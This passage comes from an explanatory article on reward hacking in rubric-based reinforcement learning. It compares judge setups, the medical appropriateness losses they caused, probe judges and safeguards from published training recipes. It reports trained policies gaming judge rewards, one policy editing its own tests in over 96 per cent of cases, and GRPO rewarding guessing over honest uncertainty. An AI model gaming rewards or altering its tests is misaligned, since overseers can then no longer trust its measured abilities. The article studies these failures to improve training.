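| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Criteria marked separately and added | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
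| Same, with a strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

The proposed method, ProRubric, rewrites a long checklist as two to five broader requirements. Each describes what a good response must achieve and what would make it fail, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost.

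Shorter responses were hardly more appropriate, so length was more a symptom than the cause. The KL penalty preserved appropriateness by keeping the policy close to the untrained model, but this also prevented most of the gain in coverage.

Grouping left the wording of the criteria unchanged, so its results support the argument about addition. But in medicine, asking the judge for one overall score after it had read the checklist worked as well as ProRubric. Under ordinary addition, including one more criterion, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. The missing criterion and the method of addition both seem to matter, although the new criterion closely resembles what the physician criteria measure.

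None of these RL methods beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT dataset mixed medicine, science, dialogue and writing, and each example response was the one out of six that scored highest on its rubric. In medicine, SFT gave an appropriateness score of 66.3 and coverage about equal to ProRubric's. Rubrics can thus be useful for choosing training examples even when they are poor rewards for RL. However, SFT lowered the larger 8-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA-Diamond by 12 points.

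### The damage depends on the task and the judge

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the appropriateness of their responses on four general criteria, such as relevance and lack of repetition. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna then each compared responses from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred the untrained model's response, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

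| Domain | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred untrained | GPT-5.6-luna preferred untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Training improved writing, which many recipes leave to judges, on every measure. The team doesn't know why, but suggests that policies trained on writing may work new material into the text instead of appending it. The two judges could also share a preference that human readers don't have.

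In science, the judges disagreed almost completely about which responses were better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the trained policy's answers higher for being more complete, despite their length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not. An experimenter who used only one judge could have reported either a clear success or clear reward hacking, depending on the judge.

The measured size of the medical loss depends on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, but by only 8.2 when the judge was a model from the training judge's family. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with individual physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced accuracy measure), so its scores deserve more weight than a single model's usually would. However, no physician compared the trained policies' responses.

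### A more accurate judge can be a worse reward

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to make judging more efficient. They are a different team from the one behind step-wise rubric rewards. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read the verdict from a model's internal activations, so the model didn't have to write it out. They tested the judges against GPT-4o's labels on fixed responses, then used the judges to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on science questions. GPT-4o scored the resulting policies on 100 new questions.

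| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed responses (macro-F1) | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B, written verdict | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The untrained policy scored 0.232, so training with any of the judges improved it. But the probe that agreed best with GPT-4o produced the weakest trained policy. In a sample of late training rollouts, the probe gave nearly every response a reward of 1.000, and rewards within a group typically differed by only 0.0005. One response from this policy contained repeated stray formatting and got 0 from GPT-4o.

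This suggests a large gap between the reward and actual quality, though the two figures come from different questions. The team wasn't testing for over-optimisation and didn't track when the scores diverged. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which would have magnified the tiny differences between rewards.

In the study's small human check, a team member compared responses without knowing which model had written them, preferring the policy trained with the 1.7B probe on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained one on six. The improvement was therefore visible to a person, but the check didn't include the policy trained with the 8B probe.

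### Policies exploit verifiers too

A policy can also exploit a reward that involves no judge. In the arithmetic experiment by Damani and colleagues, the policy trained with ordinary RL edited its own tests in more than 96 per cent of cases. The tests ran correctly but no longer measured whether the policy could do arithmetic.

Guessable answers cause a milder problem. If a policy guesses at random on a four-option question, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one rollout in a group of 16 is correct. On average four are correct, in which case each gets an advantage of about 1.7 under GRPO. An honest "I don't know" earns no reward, so the reward favours guessing.

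People can usually inspect the test file or the reasoning to confirm that a policy has exploited a verifier. But when a judge and an independent model disagree about medical advice, only an expert can tell which is right.

### Which safeguards do the experiments support?

The studies bear on several precautions in published recipes, though none tests a recipe as its developers ran it:

| Safeguard | Example | Relevant evidence |
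|---|---|---|
| Few steps with the judged reward | DeepSeek-R1 | Supported, but the safe number varies widely |
| Strong judge | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Reduces undeserved credit, but doesn't fix gaps in the rubric |
| Essential criteria that act as a gate | RLR³ | Grouping criteria recovered about a third of the medical loss |
| Several alternative rubrics | Kimi K2.5 | Varying the criteria slowed the decline |
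| Length control | Nemotron 3 Nano | Shortened responses without making them more appropriate |
| SFT where a reliable reward is hard to design | MiMo-V2.6 | Beat rubric-based RL on medical appropriateness |

Developers can't simply copy DeepSeek-AI's 400 steps when deciding how early to stop, because scores began to fall at different points in different experiments. The independent scores in Yang and colleagues' main runs peaked after 200 steps or more. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medical appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, which used only 3,200 prompts.

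These experiments don't test other safeguards. None updates the judge during RL, as Kimi K2 does with verified results and MiniMax-M1 does when responses grow too long, or trains the judge and the policy as one model, as DeepSeek-V4 does. Kimi K2 also bans self-praise. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies wrote long self-evaluations to fool judges, but these experiments don't measure whether such a ban works.

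The policies in these studies had at most 32 billion parameters and trained on rubric rewards alone. Most large recipes mix judged prompts with mathematics and code, and the verified rewards might limit how far a policy drifts towards the judge's preferences. Testing this would require two runs with the same judged prompts, one with verifiable tasks and one without, and an independent judge to score both throughout training.
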